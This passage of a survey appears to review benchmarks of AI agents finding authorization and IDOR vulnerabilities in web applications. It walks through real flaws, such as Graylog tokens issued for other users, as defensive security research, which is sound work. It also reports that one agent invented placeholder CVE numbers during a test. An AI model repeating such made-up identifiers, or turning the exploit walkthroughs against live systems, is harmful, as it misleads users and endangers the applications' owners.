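| Logs a failure but lets the request continue | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

A check that tests the wrong person, or lets the request continue after a failure, is faulty in almost any application. Whether a permission is too weak depends on what the application requires for that operation. The direct audit caught 10 of the 12 faults in logic but only 4 of the 19 weak permissions, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001). This suggests the model was much better at following what a check does than at judging whether it was strict enough.

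Using the same model, the two agents closed most of that difference. They could read the rest of the repository, where other routes may show which permission an operation normally requires, although the study does not establish that they used this evidence. Codex also flagged more of the 31 undamaged fixes, 7 compared with 4 for the direct audit and 3 for Claude Code.

Real flaws may be harder for agents too when the code contains a misleading check. In another set of confirmed vulnerabilities, Claude Code identified the abused operation in 22 of 43 cases with no check beyond login and in 12 of 32 cases where another check was present but ineffective. Codex identified it in 25 and 15 cases, respectively. Both agents did worse in the second group, but the differences are small enough to be chance.

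### Stronger models and longer thinking

Neither the FLINT study, which used only the low setting, nor Li and colleagues' study compared thinking budgets. Li and colleagues compared two prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one that set out NEO's three steps and one that asked for the final answer directly. With the first prompt, the model found 17 of the 20 verified flaws and made four false reports. With the second, it found 11 and made nine false reports. This suggests that intermediate steps help with authorization, but the difference is only six flaws, and the step-by-step prompt gave the model a method as well as room to reason.

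NEO was also tested with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. GPT-5 mini raised the fewest false alarms. The models sometimes missed complicated flaws at low temperatures and found more at medium temperatures.

When the researchers replaced DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the share of pairs that FLINT told apart fell from 63 to 30 percent. V4-Pro listed no operations for 22 of 141 routes, compared with 6 for V4.1-Flash, and FLINT cannot judge an operation that the model leaves out. The researchers had written their prompts while working with V4.1-Flash, so the drop is probably due more to a poor fit between V4-Pro and the scaffold than to weaker judgement.

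Results varied even when the model and prompts stayed the same. When the researchers had V4.1-Flash analyze all the repaired routes a second time, FLINT again flagged 61 of the 69 vulnerable versions, but the number of repaired versions it flagged rose from 21 to 34. A comparison of thinking budgets on this task would need several runs at each setting, or researchers could mistake that much variation for an effect of reasoning.

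## Finding a missing check in a whole application

A model can judge an authorization check only if it reads the route that needs one. Someone auditing a whole application starts with hundreds of routes and doesn't know which are flawed. Recall in such a search depends on both finding and judging:

`recall = coverage × judgement`

Coverage is the share of flawed routes that the model reads, and judgement is the share of those routes that it reports as flawed. Better reasoning should mainly improve judgement. If a model reads 15 percent of the flawed routes, even perfect judgement leaves 85 percent of them undetected.

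Duarte and colleagues designed their system, ABSENTIA, to raise coverage, and they compared it with the same model searching on its own.

### From a list of routes to a forbidden request

ABSENTIA reads an application's source code without running it. It works in five steps:

1. An agent identifies the application's framework, database libraries and login system. It also works out how the application decides who may see which records, for instance by ownership or by ranked roles.
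2. Two more agents independently write search patterns for this application's routes, request values, database queries and authorization checks. In Indico, for example, `session.user` marks the caller. An ordinary program runs the patterns over the code and builds a map that links each route to the code behind it.
3. A fresh agent takes each route, opens its code and follows the calls it makes.
4. That agent writes down what the route must guarantee. For route B in the invoicing application, this would be that only the account that owns an invoice can retrieve it.
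5. The agent looks for the code that enforces each guarantee, then tries to describe a request that the route would accept although the guarantee forbids it. For route B, the owner of invoice 1041 would request invoice 1042.

Duarte and colleagues call the last two steps invariant falsification. An invariant is a property that should always hold. If the agent can describe a request that breaks the invariant, it files a report with the invariant, the relevant lines of code, the request and its effect. This format makes it hard to report a vague suspicion that the code looks wrong.

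A later stage combines findings from different routes. One route might let users choose the name of an uploaded file, which is harmless unless another route serves that file to anyone who requests it. None of the flaws in the main test needed this stage, so the results provide little evidence of how well it works.

The agents read only the routes on the map, so they never check a route that the patterns miss. In FLINT, the system in *Suspected Until Inspected*, a model instead lists the functions that handle requests. A program then discards any function that does not exist in the code, but it does not add any that the model missed.

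### Thirty published flaws

Duarte and colleagues tested ABSENTIA on BAC-BENCH, their collection of 30 published authorization flaws from 25 open-source applications in Python, TypeScript and JavaScript. Fifteen are IDORs, ten are cases of missing authorization, and five have other access-control labels. The median application has 220 routes and 151,000 lines of server code. Each entry includes the vulnerable and repaired versions of the code, and a security researcher checked every entry against the advisory and the fix.

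A report counted as a detection only if it concerned the right file or route and described the published flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the description matched the flaw, without knowing which tool had written the report, and a human reviewer agreed with its judgment in 81 of 85 cases.

All three methods in the table used MiniMax-2.5, an open-weight model. The undirected agent received the repository and a request to audit it. The next method used ABSENTIA's map and gave each agent one route, but the agent had to report only a weakness class and a reason.

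| Method | Flaws found (of 30) | Average reports | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Undirected agent | 3 | 6 | 73.6% |
| Route by route | 18 | 119 | 40.5% |
| Route by route with falsification (ABSENTIA) | 19 | 77 | 50.8% |

CodeQL and Semgrep's rule-based scanner found none of the 30 flaws. On the repaired code, ABSENTIA no longer reported 17 of the 19 flaws it had found. It still reported the other two, so it had probably misdiagnosed them.

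The undirected agent used an average of 59 of its 200 allowed turns. In 24 of the 30 runs, it treated the audit as finished and stopped. In the other six, it filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It made few reports, and most were correct, but they seldom concerned the published flaw.

Reading route by route accounts for almost all of the gain in recall, but the two agents did not use the same amount of computing. The undirected agent had one session per application, while ABSENTIA started a session for every route, at about $0.20 each and a median of $44 per application. Duarte and colleagues did not test how many flaws hundreds of pooled undirected sessions would find for the same money. The extra flaws ABSENTIA found therefore came from both better direction and much more reading.

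The difference between 18 and 19 is too small to be meaningful, because ABSENTIA's results vary from run to run. Duarte and colleagues ran it five times on each of the eight smallest test cases. It found an average of 68 percent of the flaws per run, with 75 percent found in at least one run and 50 percent in all five.

### Fewer reports, and perhaps not better ones

Falsification cut the number of reports by a third, but it is less certain that the removed reports were false. Duarte and colleagues estimated precision by having Claude Opus 4.8 check up to 20 randomly chosen reports per method in each test case. Based on its verdicts, falsification raised precision by 10 points.

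One of the paper's authors, a security reviewer, then judged 100 of the same reports without seeing the model's verdicts. On the 73 reports that both the reviewer and Opus 4.8 treated as authorization claims, the reviewer confirmed 42 percent with falsification and 43 percent without it. Opus 4.8 had confirmed 50 percent with falsification and 43 percent without it. Duarte and colleagues acknowledge that the human check did not reproduce the improvement.

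This result doesn't rule out the improvement either. The percentages are consistent with 16 of 38 reports and 15 of 35, and samples that small could easily hide a real difference of 10 percentage points.

Falsification appears to discard some correct reports. If the reviewer's rates held for all reports, the average number of correct ones would fall from about 51 to 32, so falsification would discard real flaws almost as readily as false alarms. By Opus 4.8's rates, the number would fall from about 48 to 39. Both estimates are rough because they come from multiplying averages. Developers would still read about two reports for every real flaw, and ABSENTIA's confidence ratings would give them little help in choosing where to start because most reports receive the highest rating.

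### How coverage limits the value of judgement

ABSENTIA's map contained the vulnerable route in 27 of the 30 cases (90 percent coverage), and its agents reported the flaw in 19 of those 27 (70 percent judgement). Of the 11 flaws it missed, 3 were on routes that never reached an agent, and 8 were on routes that an agent read without reporting the flaw.

Duarte and colleagues did not measure the undirected agent's coverage, but if its judgement was also 70 percent, its recall of 10 percent implies that it read about 14 percent of the vulnerable routes. Perfect judgement would then raise its recall only to 14 percent. With ABSENTIA's map, the same improvement would raise recall from 63 to 90 percent. Better reasoning may therefore improve a model's results much more when it is given the places to look than when it searches alone.

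Finding the relevant code can be hard even for an agent that knows what the flaw is. In *VulnGym*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a repository and the title and description of a published vulnerability. The agents had to identify where an attacker's request enters, where the flaw takes effect, and the path between them. On 31 advisories with long paths, the best combination of model and scaffold located 7.

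| Model | Claude Code | OpenHands | MiniSWE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The scaffold that worked well for one model did not work well for another, although the counts are too small to rank them. The scoring also required an agent to come within five lines of both places, so some agents may have understood a flaw and still failed. The collection includes unsafe operations as well as missing checks, and the trouble locating code is evidently not limited to authorization.

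*DREA* (2026) describes a system in which a stronger reasoning model forms a hypothesis about a function and then directs the search for evidence. The paper attributes most of the system's improvement over fixed context to this directed search. However, someone must first choose the function for the system to examine.

A scaffold can also favour some classes of vulnerability over others. Okta's *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) reports that four sequences of search steps, run on hundreds of repositories, tended to find different types of vulnerability. Changing the scaffold could therefore widen or narrow the gap between logic flaws and pattern-rich flaws, even with the same model.

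### One model upgrade on two kinds of flaw

Duarte and colleagues also replaced MiniMax-2.5 with the more capable Claude Sonnet 5, once on authorization flaws and once on injection. This is one of the few cases with results on both kinds of flaw for the same upgrade in the same scaffold.

The authorization test gave Sonnet 5 the 27 vulnerable routes that MiniMax-2.5 had mapped. The injection test used Sonnet 5 for every stage of ABSENTIA on the Python version of the OWASP Benchmark, an artificial application with 677 labelled injection cases, 240 of them vulnerable. The injection figures are averages over ten categories.

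| Measure | MiniMax-2.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gain in recall | Fall in misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Authorization flaws found | 19 of 27 (70%) | 22 of 27 (81%) | 11 points | 38% |
| Injection flaws found | 85% | 95% | 10 points | 67% |
| Safe injection cases flagged | 42% | 14% | | |

The upgrade raised recall by about the same number of percentage points for both classes, so the gap hardly changed. But it eliminated a larger proportion of injection misses. The missed share fell from 15 to 5 percent for injection and from 30 to 19 percent for authorization. The difference is larger if the three unmapped routes are counted, because Sonnet 5 could not find them either. Authorization misses then fall from 11 to 8, a 27 percent drop.

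These numbers are only suggestive. Sonnet 5 found four authorization flaws that MiniMax-2.5 missed, but it also missed one that MiniMax-2.5 found. Chance could easily produce a difference this large (p ≈ 0.4), and repeated runs of the same model varied by a similar amount.

The two tests also differ in difficulty. The injection cases are artificial, and Sonnet 5 found every vulnerable case in nine of the ten categories. The upgrade raised recall only from 45 to 50 percent in the tenth category, code injection, but from 60 to 100 percent in SQL injection. Its effect varied far more among kinds of injection than between injection and authorization.

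The large drop in false alarms can't be confirmed for authorization, because real applications don't come with a list of safe routes. It is therefore unclear whether Sonnet 5 improved as much at recognizing a sufficient ownership check. The upgrade doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since the two models differ in many other ways. Sonnet 5's training data may also have included some of the answers. Duarte and colleagues argue from the stated training cutoff of MiniMax's model family that its training data predates the advisories, but they don't argue this for Sonnet 5.

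### Semgrep's benchmarks of 2026

Semgrep's commercial product, Semgrep Multimodal, also separates finding code from judging it. According to Semgrep's *Operationalizing AI-Powered Detection* (2026), static analysis picks out places that may matter for security and collects the relevant functions, calls and data flows. A language model then judges each small collection of code. In that May test, the product found 8.2 times as many real vulnerabilities as Claude Opus 4.6 alone.

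Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (June 2026) compares several ways of using Claude Opus 4.8. The guided prompt described the target flaws, what to skip and how to search. Claude Security is Anthropic's own scaffold.

| Use of Opus 4.8 | Precision | Recall | Cost per correct report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Guided prompt | 71.4% | 12.6% | $0.77 |
| Claude Security | 63.6% | 12.2% | $72.55 |
| Semgrep Multimodal | 69.4% | 43.5% | $0.62 |

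Semgrep's product and the prompt had almost the same precision, so the product's higher recall did not come from reporting indiscriminately. Semgrep attributes the higher recall to better coverage, saying that models on their own miss up to 90 percent of an application's endpoints. Claude Security's result shows that a scaffold does not always help.

The June post doesn't name the class of vulnerability, but it was probably IDOR. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), published ten days later, reports nearly the same combined score (an F1 of 53 percent) for the same model and product on a dataset described as IDOR only. The June result should not be read as covering vulnerabilities in general.

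In Semgrep's August test on four repositories, Semgrep Multimodal found 59.9 percent of the known IDORs and Mythos in Claude Security found 13.9 percent, though Semgrep Multimodal had lower precision (57.5 percent). Semgrep Multimodal reported 63 real IDORs that Mythos missed, 40 of them in all three of its runs.

Semgrep sells the product that won both comparisons, and the August comparison was uneven, as Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) partly acknowledges. Claude Security was looking for many classes of vulnerability at once. Mythos was available only inside the Claude Security scaffold, so its low recall may reflect the scaffold more than the model.

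### Where the labels came from

Recall is measured against a list of known flaws, so the figure depends on what that list includes. Semgrep's list has 275 places in the four repositories, each reviewed by hand, and 144 of them are real IDORs. Semgrep does not explain how it chose those places. If many came from its own product's reports, the list would favour flaws the product can find and leave out those only its competitors can find.

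The results for one repository count against the simplest version of that suspicion. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) lists 27 real IDORs there, and five models and Semgrep's product together missed 17 of them, so the list must have had other sources as well. It could still favour the product overall. Semgrep could settle this by publishing how it learned of each flaw.

The scores may not all be based on the same list of flaws, either. Mythos's 13.9 percent is 20 of 144. For Opus 4.8 in the same comparison, the published recall of 14.3 percent and precision of 68.0 percent fit 17 correct reports out of 25, measured against 119 flaws. Several other models' figures also fit 119. A language model decided which of Mythos's reports matched a known flaw, while fixed rules decided this for the other models. These differences are too small to explain a gap between 14 and 60 percent, but they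 make Semgrep's ranking of Mythos against the prompted models unreliable.

BAC-BENCH is stronger in this respect because the vulnerabilities in it come from published advisories. But it includes only 30, and its creators also built the system that did best on it.

### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

One reply to these results is that scaffolding makes up for weaknesses that the next model will not have. Clint Gibler, who leads cybersecurity work at OpenAI, makes a moderate version of this argument in a passage that Semgrep quotes. He argues that a better model can match earlier results with less scaffolding, but that better scaffolding will still improve its results.

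Semgrep compared its product with the model alone for three generations, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. In every comparison, the product's recall was three to eight times the model's. The advantage shrank from seven or eight times in early tests to 3.5 times in June. Semgrep attributes the change to a better prompt, which roughly doubled the models' recall, so the change is weaker support for the reply than it seems. The prompt included a search strategy, which provided a little of what the scaffold provides.

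Later results with only the guided prompt are more favourable to the reply. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) reports recall of 23.5 percent for Opus 4.7, 14.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 58.8 percent for Opus 5. Opus 5's recall nearly equals what Semgrep's own product achieved later that month. But eleven days after publishing the 58.8 percent figure, Semgrep reported 38.2 percent for Opus 5 on what it described as the same benchmark, and did not explain the change.

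Even the lower figure is 24 points above Opus 4.8's, so a new model can make a large difference without an added scaffold. But Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7, so upgrading the model is not a reliable substitute for a scaffold.

Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* (2026) allows a more direct test because it reports IDOR recall for the same models with and without Semgrep's scaffold.

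| Model | Guided prompt | Semgrep Multimodal | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21% | 32% | 11 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 36% | 22 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% | 73% | 48 points |

From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, recall rose by 11 points with the prompt and 37 points inside the scaffold. This would be expected if the newer model judges routes better but still overlooks most of them when it searches alone. Precision inside the scaffold fell from 73 to 53 percent, so Sol was also more likely to report doubtful cases, which may explain some of the gain. Semgrep's *Evaluating GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra, and Sol* (2026) also describes much higher recall with some loss of precision.

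The table also shows that Semgrep's results can vary widely. Opus 4.8's recall with a guided prompt rose from 12.6 percent in June to 21 percent in July, while its recall inside the scaffold fell from 43.5 to 32 percent. Recall was therefore about 3.5 times as high with the scaffold in the June post, but only 1.5 times as high in the July post. Scaffolding gave a large benefit in every comparison with Semgrep's product, but the size of the benefit varies too much to rely on any one figure.

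### Flaws that every model missed

Low coverage does not explain all the misses. In its July audit, Semgrep ran five models five times each on its hardest repository. Each found about 15 percent of the 27 known IDORs per run. Together they found 8, only one more than the best model found alone.

Semgrep tested whether the models understood the flaws they reported. When it repaired a flaw, the models stopped reporting it. When it renamed the variables and functions, each model repeated 78 to 100 percent of its reports. The models also flagged almost none of the safe look-alikes, but this is weaker evidence of understanding, because a model that reports so few real flaws may not have examined most of the look-alikes.

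About half of the 19 flaws that all five models missed had authorization logic spread along the request path, much like the scattered checks in Semgrep's earlier IDOR study. The rest were missing ownership checks on routes for documents, prompts and tools, even though the models found the same mistake on file downloads. Semgrep suggests that the models had learned the file-download case because tutorials often use it to illustrate IDOR.

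The models may also never have opened those other routes. A log of the files they read would distinguish the two explanations, but Semgrep does not report one. Semgrep's own product found only 2 of the 19 missed flaws, even though it lists endpoints systematically and directs a model to each one. This suggests that the models' judgement was at fault, provided the list included those routes.

Semgrep also tested one model, GLM-5.2, on server-side request forgery in the same repository. The model found 5.6 percent of the known flaws over its runs, compared with 22 percent for IDOR. Request forgery is one of the data-tracing classes that taint analysis is designed to find. This is weak evidence, from one model and one repository, but it suggests that low recall may not be specific to authorization flaws.

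Broader searches can produce much less agreement. In a test reported in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026), Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 in one scaffold on three open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false positives, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, 100 had each been found by only one model, and just one had been found by all three. If the models had found nearly all the flaws, their findings would have overlapped more, so they probably missed many. Running several models would help a team much more in Echo's test than in Semgrep's, where the models mostly found the same few flaws.

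## Working out rules the code does not state

A reviewer who has found the right route and read the code around it still has to know what the application is meant to allow. Liu and colleagues call this the intended policy and distinguish it from the implemented policy, which is what the code actually allows. Anyone with the code can run it to test the implemented policy, but a reviewer usually has to infer the intended one.

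Working out an unstated rule is hard even when someone else has already found the flaw. In Liu and colleagues' test of repairs, 23 percent of the patches that applied and compiled enforced a wrong or incomplete rule, while only 6 percent put the check in the wrong place.

### Evidence for an unwritten rule

Similar code is often the best evidence of an unstated rule. If nine routes in the invoicing application compare the invoice's account with the caller's and a tenth does not, the tenth is probably wrong. Conventional tools used this idea before language models did. *Suspected Until Inspected* cites programs that compare what different roles can do, or compare the checks on different paths to a database query. In ABSENTIA, Duarte and colleagues make the inference an explicit step by having each agent state what its route must guarantee.

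Comparing similar code fails if all ten routes lack the check, because then none of them stands out. It also fails if the tenth route is a deliberate exception.

*Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a bookstore application. The documentation states that publishers can view their own books but does not define "own". A schema gives each book an owner, and the code sets that owner to the publisher's username. A reader needs all three to work out the rule. A comment in the code adds an exception that a publisher called Dante may open a particular book that belongs to William. A reviewer who worked out the rule but missed the comment would report Dante's access as a flaw.

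Mostofa and colleagues' system uses language models to write an application's policy from its code, comments and documentation. To test the policies for 228 repositories, different models wrote requests from the same evidence. The policies returned the expected answer for between 76 and almost 100 percent of the requests, depending on the policy language and the models. The researchers acknowledge that both sets of models could misread the evidence in the same way, but human reviewers accepted more than 90 percent of a sample of 390 tests.

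Models can therefore often recover a rule that is documented somewhere in the repository. But these repositories may be easier than most, because their developers had all chosen a dedicated language for access rules. People still found the rules hard to write, and 41 to 56 percent of the developers' own policies, depending on the language, failed its validation tool.

### A token for someone else

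Users of Graylog, an application for managing logs, can create access tokens that let programs act on their behalf. According to Graylog's *Special Notice* (2025), versions 6.2.0 to 6.2.3 had a flaw that let anyone with an account create a token for the local administrator, or for any other user whose ID they knew. The attacker could use the token to act with that user's rights.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, use this flaw as their main example. In simplified form, the code did the following:

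```java
User futureOwner = loadUserById(userId);   // named in the request
User currentUser = getCurrentUser();       // the caller

if (!isPermitted(USERS_TOKENCREATE, currentUser.getName()))
    throw new ForbiddenException();

// The code then creates a token that belongs to futureOwner
```

Suppose Alice, an ordinary user, requests a token and names Bob, an administrator, as its owner. The code checks whether Alice may create tokens for herself. She may, so the code creates a token for Bob and gives it to her. The fix replaces `currentUser` with `futureOwner` in the check, so that it tests whether Alice may create tokens for Bob.

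The mistake resembles the Indico bug but is less obvious. Everyone passed Indico's check, while Graylog's could still reject a caller who had no right to create tokens at all. A reader has to notice that the check applies to one user and the token belongs to another, and then decide whether the application forbids that combination.

Graylog allows administrators, but not regular users, to create tokens for other users. This policy appears in the names of two tests that the fix touched, which OSV's *CVE-2025-53106* (2025) lists: `adminCanCreateTokensForOtherUsers` and `regularUserCannotCreateTokensForOtherUsers`. A rule that callers may create tokens only for themselves would wrongly block administrators. Graylog advised customers to search their audit logs for tokens that one user had created for another, but warned that some of these could be legitimate.

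The fix corrected the rule for creating tokens but left a similar flaw in the code for deleting them, in the same source file. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55867* (2026), Graylog checked whether the caller could delete tokens belonging to the user named in the web address. It then deleted whichever token the request identified, without confirming that the token belonged to that user. Alice could put her own ID in the address and delete Bob's token. This flaw also dates from version 6.2.0, but it became public only in August 2026, 14 months after Graylog announced the first one.

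### 132 flaws with the names removed

AnonVul, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, contains 132 flaws from real open-source software. Yang and colleagues classify all 132 as business-logic flaws, including authorization flaws such as Graylog's. The flaws became public between January 2025 and March 2026, so a model might recognise some of them from its training data.

To make that less likely, the researchers removed product names, version numbers and other identifying details from the source code and the running application. They kept the roles, permissions and workflows. For example, they renamed Graylog "operations-console" and changed 13 other details. The researchers then replayed a known attack to confirm it still worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the repaired one.

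The study tested six agents in two settings. In the black-box setting, an agent had the running application, an ordinary user's access and a description of that user's task. In the grey-box setting, it could also read the source code. The agent's instructions were to look for logic flaws, but they did not identify the one that counted. Each agent had one attempt per flaw in each setting, with a limit of 20 minutes and $5, for a total of 1,584 attempts.

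A hidden oracle determined whether each attempt had succeeded. For Graylog, it identified the caller and the token's owner from recorded requests, and counted an attempt as successful only if an unauthorised caller had obtained a real token for someone else. The server's response alone could not show this, because it looks the same when users create tokens for themselves. Yang and colleagues reviewed all the runs and found no wrong verdicts.

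| Agent | Black-box | Grey-box | Both settings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Claude Code) | 19.7% | 26.5% | 23.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Claude Code) | 15.9% | 21.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (Codex) | 11.4% | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| GLM 5.2 (mini-swe-agent) | 13.6% | 21.2% | 17.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 (mini-swe-agent) | 4.5% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 (mini-swe-agent) | 1.5% | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| All six | 11.1% | 18.1% | 14.6% |

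Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding in 61 of 264 attempts (23.11 percent). Across both settings, the six agents together found 63 of the 132 flaws, and 43 of those were found by at least two agents.

Source code helped every agent, but 82 percent of the grey-box attempts still failed. This may be because the code shows directly what the application does but only indirectly what it should do. The short time limit may also have contributed.

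These figures measure how often agents found the chosen vulnerability. The oracle recognised only that one, so an agent that found a different real flaw received no credit, though its work could have been useful in a real audit.

### Authorization compared with other logic flaws

The agents did much better on some kinds of logic flaw than on others. For each property, the table compares the agents' success rate on flaws that have it with their rate on all flaws that don't.

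| Property of the flaw | Difference in success rate |
|---|---:|
| Depends on linking a user to an object | +10.8 points |
| Involves authorization | +9.0 points |
| Involves a workflow or callback | −11.9 points |
| Depends on semantic context | −15.3 points |

No agent found any of the flaws in the last group, which require interpreting what an operation means in its context. Given that, a difference of 15.3 points implies that the group has only six flaws. If these were no harder than the rest, the chance that all six would be among the 69 unsolved flaws would be about 2 percent. This suggests that they are harder, but the researchers compared many properties, and some large differences would probably appear by chance.

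Authorization flaws may be easier to find than workflow flaws because many applications need the same check, whether this user may act on this object. An agent can often test that check by sending one request as the wrong user. To test for a workflow flaw, it may first need to work out the proper order of steps and bring the application into the right state. Logic flaws therefore vary in difficulty, and good results on IDOR, such as those in Semgrep's benchmarks, are weak evidence of how a model would do on skipped payments or repeated refunds.

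### Why the attempts failed

Yang and colleagues examined all 1,353 failed attempts and assigned each to one of five main causes.

| Main cause of failure | All six agents | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Did not infer the policy | 34.6% | 59.1% | 20.8% | 28.1% |
| Did not carry a test through | 24.2% | 9.4% | 6.0% | 55.8% |
| Pursued the wrong direction | 22.2% | 10.3% | 50.9% | 7.6% |
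| Misjudged its own results | 14.4% | 18.2% | 17.1% | 3.2% |
| Did not use evidence it had seen | 4.5% | 3.0% | 5.1% | 5.2% |

A flaw in Gitea, which hosts software projects, illustrates the most common cause. A collaborator with read-only access could obtain an unpublished release with a single request, which the application should have refused. In the black-box setting, GPT-5.4 found four other real defects but never identified that the release was unpublished or that the application should refuse the collaborator. Opus 4.8 worked this out in both settings.

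Other agents failed at more practical steps. In the online-shop software Spree, GLM 5.2 read the relevant code but spent its attempt requesting order numbers it had made up, and never created a real order to test. In UnoPim, which manages product catalogues, MiniMax M2.5 took a response as proof that its attack had worked, although the page showed "401 Unauthorized".

Opus 4.8's high share of policy failures does not mean that it was worse at inferring policies. Each failure has only one main cause, and an agent that cannot carry out a test may fail before it needs to infer the policy. Kimi K2.6 usually failed at this earlier stage. As agents get better at operating software, errors in inferring the policy may make up a larger share of their remaining failures.

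GPT-5.4 fits that pattern less closely, because half its failures were attributed to pursuing the wrong direction. But this cause can be hard to distinguish from failing to infer a policy. In the teaching platform Moodle, GPT-5.4 investigated exposed installation files instead of testing whether a coordinator could read another group's data. A reviewer could also describe this as a failure to infer that the boundary between groups mattered. If many of its other failures were similar, the table undercounts failures to infer policy.

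Longer reasoning could plausibly help with some of these failures. One flaw in Keycloak, a login system, let a caller obtain a token for a disabled user. Agents found both the disabled user and the function for exchanging tokens, but in 12 attempts none combined them in one request. But Yang and colleagues did not vary the reasoning effort level, so their results cannot show whether longer reasoning would have helped.

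### An hour and fifty dollars

The researchers did vary the overall budget. They chose ten flaws that all six agents had missed and raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50 per attempt. They also added two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

Of the 160 planned attempts, 8 succeeded. Safeguards blocked all 20 attempts by GPT-6 Astra, so the test provides no evidence about that model's ability. They also blocked one attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the attempts that ran, the success rate was 8 in 139, or about 6 percent.

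GPT-5.6 Sol had four of the eight successes, Opus 4.8 had three and GPT-5.4 had one. The successes covered three of the ten flaws. Five of them took less than 20 minutes and cost less than $5, so the original limits would have allowed them. Those five came from a new model or another attempt. Only the other three could have depended on the larger budget.

Some agents used the extra time unproductively. GPT-5.6 Sol spent an hour and $27.62 looking for a flaw in the website software Grav, testing ideas about password resets and two-factor login, but did not find it. In n8n, which automates tasks across applications, it tried 10,000 possible ID numbers without working out which users should be barred from which actions. Kimi K2.6 made 138 tool calls on XWiki and kept guessing at past vulnerabilities, even inventing placeholder CVE numbers.

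More time and money mainly let a model take more actions rather than reason longer before each one. The small gain therefore does not rule out that a higher effort level would help, although extra thinking tokens also brought limited gains in the tests on short pieces of code.

Larger budgets help more with some other security tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that agents solved more problems on Cybench as spending rose. Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver attacks a system to obtain a hidden piece of text. The gain was uneven, and additional spending brought no meaningful improvement on a test of defensive work. In AnonVul, an agent has to work out which outcome the application forbids, whereas in a capture-the-flag puzzle it already knows what counts as success.

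### Recognition and discovery

Yang and colleagues then restored the product names, package names and version numbers for 20 of the flaws, without revealing the vulnerability itself. Successes rose from 51 to 98 out of 240 attempts (21.25 to 40.83 percent). The change helped in 64 cases and hurt in 17.

That difference is too large to attribute to randomness in individual runs, although the attempts are not independent, since each flaw was attempted 12 times. One flaw, in the file server Copyparty, contributed 10 of the net gain of 47. Agents found it in 2 of 12 attempts without the name and in all 12 with it. The choice of flaws probably does not explain the gain, because the 20 flaws started with a higher success rate than the whole benchmark, and that rate would more likely have fallen in a repeat under the same conditions.

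A product's name can help an agent remember a published vulnerability, or recall how the product works and whom it is supposed to serve. In 31.3 percent of the attempts with names, the agent mentioned earlier knowledge of the software, and in 24.2 percent it mentioned knowledge or ideas about the product's vulnerabilities. In one Copyparty run, Sonnet 4.6 recalled the product's search interface before it found the flaw. An experienced human auditor would use that sort of knowledge too, so using it is not necessarily cheating.

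Knowing the product may give agents part of the missing policy. Failure to infer the policy accounted for 4.9 percent of failures when the agents had the names, compared with 34.6 percent in the main test. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of flaws and because the researchers classified some poorly documented failures in the test with names as incomplete tests.

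The software's name could also mislead the agents. When Kimi K2.6 learned that it was testing Gitea, it recalled several old vulnerabilities and spent its attempt on them instead of checking who could see unpublished releases.

Studies of other kinds of flaw found less effect from familiarity. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) tested models on 834 samples from the Linux kernel and found no measurable advantage on code that the training data might have contained. But the best model was right only 52.1 percent of the time, so there was little success that memory could explain. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) studied memory and resource errors in C and C++ and found no significant difference in reasoning mistakes between flaws published before and after the model's training data ended.

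A model's familiarity with a product might matter more for logic flaws than for other flaws, because the product's documentation can reveal its policy. Nobody has tested this directly by removing the names from both kinds of flaw in the same applications.

AnonVul weakens a common argument that models discover flaws by reasoning. Finding a logic flaw in well-known software does not by itself show that a model inferred the policy from the code. Newer models usually have newer training data, so better results on named software could come from recognition, even if the models also reason better. The results without names are probably the better guide for a company's private application, which a model cannot know by name.

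They also show that agents can find such flaws without recognising the software. The 51 successes with names removed include two by GPT-5.4 on Copyparty. Some identifying clues may have remained, but when the agents guessed which product they were testing, they were usually wrong.

### Giving a model the repository's context

Software that appears under its own name can still test whether a model can discover a flaw, if the flaw became public after the model's training data ended. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) includes seven such flaws in a test on 35 C and C++ repositories. Of the 35 flaws tested, 20 concern access control (CWE-284) and 15 concern the exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200). The paper's system, also called Antaeus, is meant to recover an application's rules by giving a model selected information from the whole repository.

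The main example comes from libvirt, which manages virtual machines. One function sets how long libvirt waits for replies from a program inside a virtual machine. Every line in it is correct, but it lacks a check that rejects callers with read-only access. Such a caller could set the waiting time to zero and disrupt the service. Nothing in the function states that changing the waiting time requires write access, but a reader can infer this from libvirt's distinction between types of connection and from similar functions that do reject read-only callers.

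Antaeus first has a model rank functions by their names, their parameters and the functions they call. Over two passes, one for each weakness class, this reduced about 187,000 functions to 6,112, including all 35 with known flaws.

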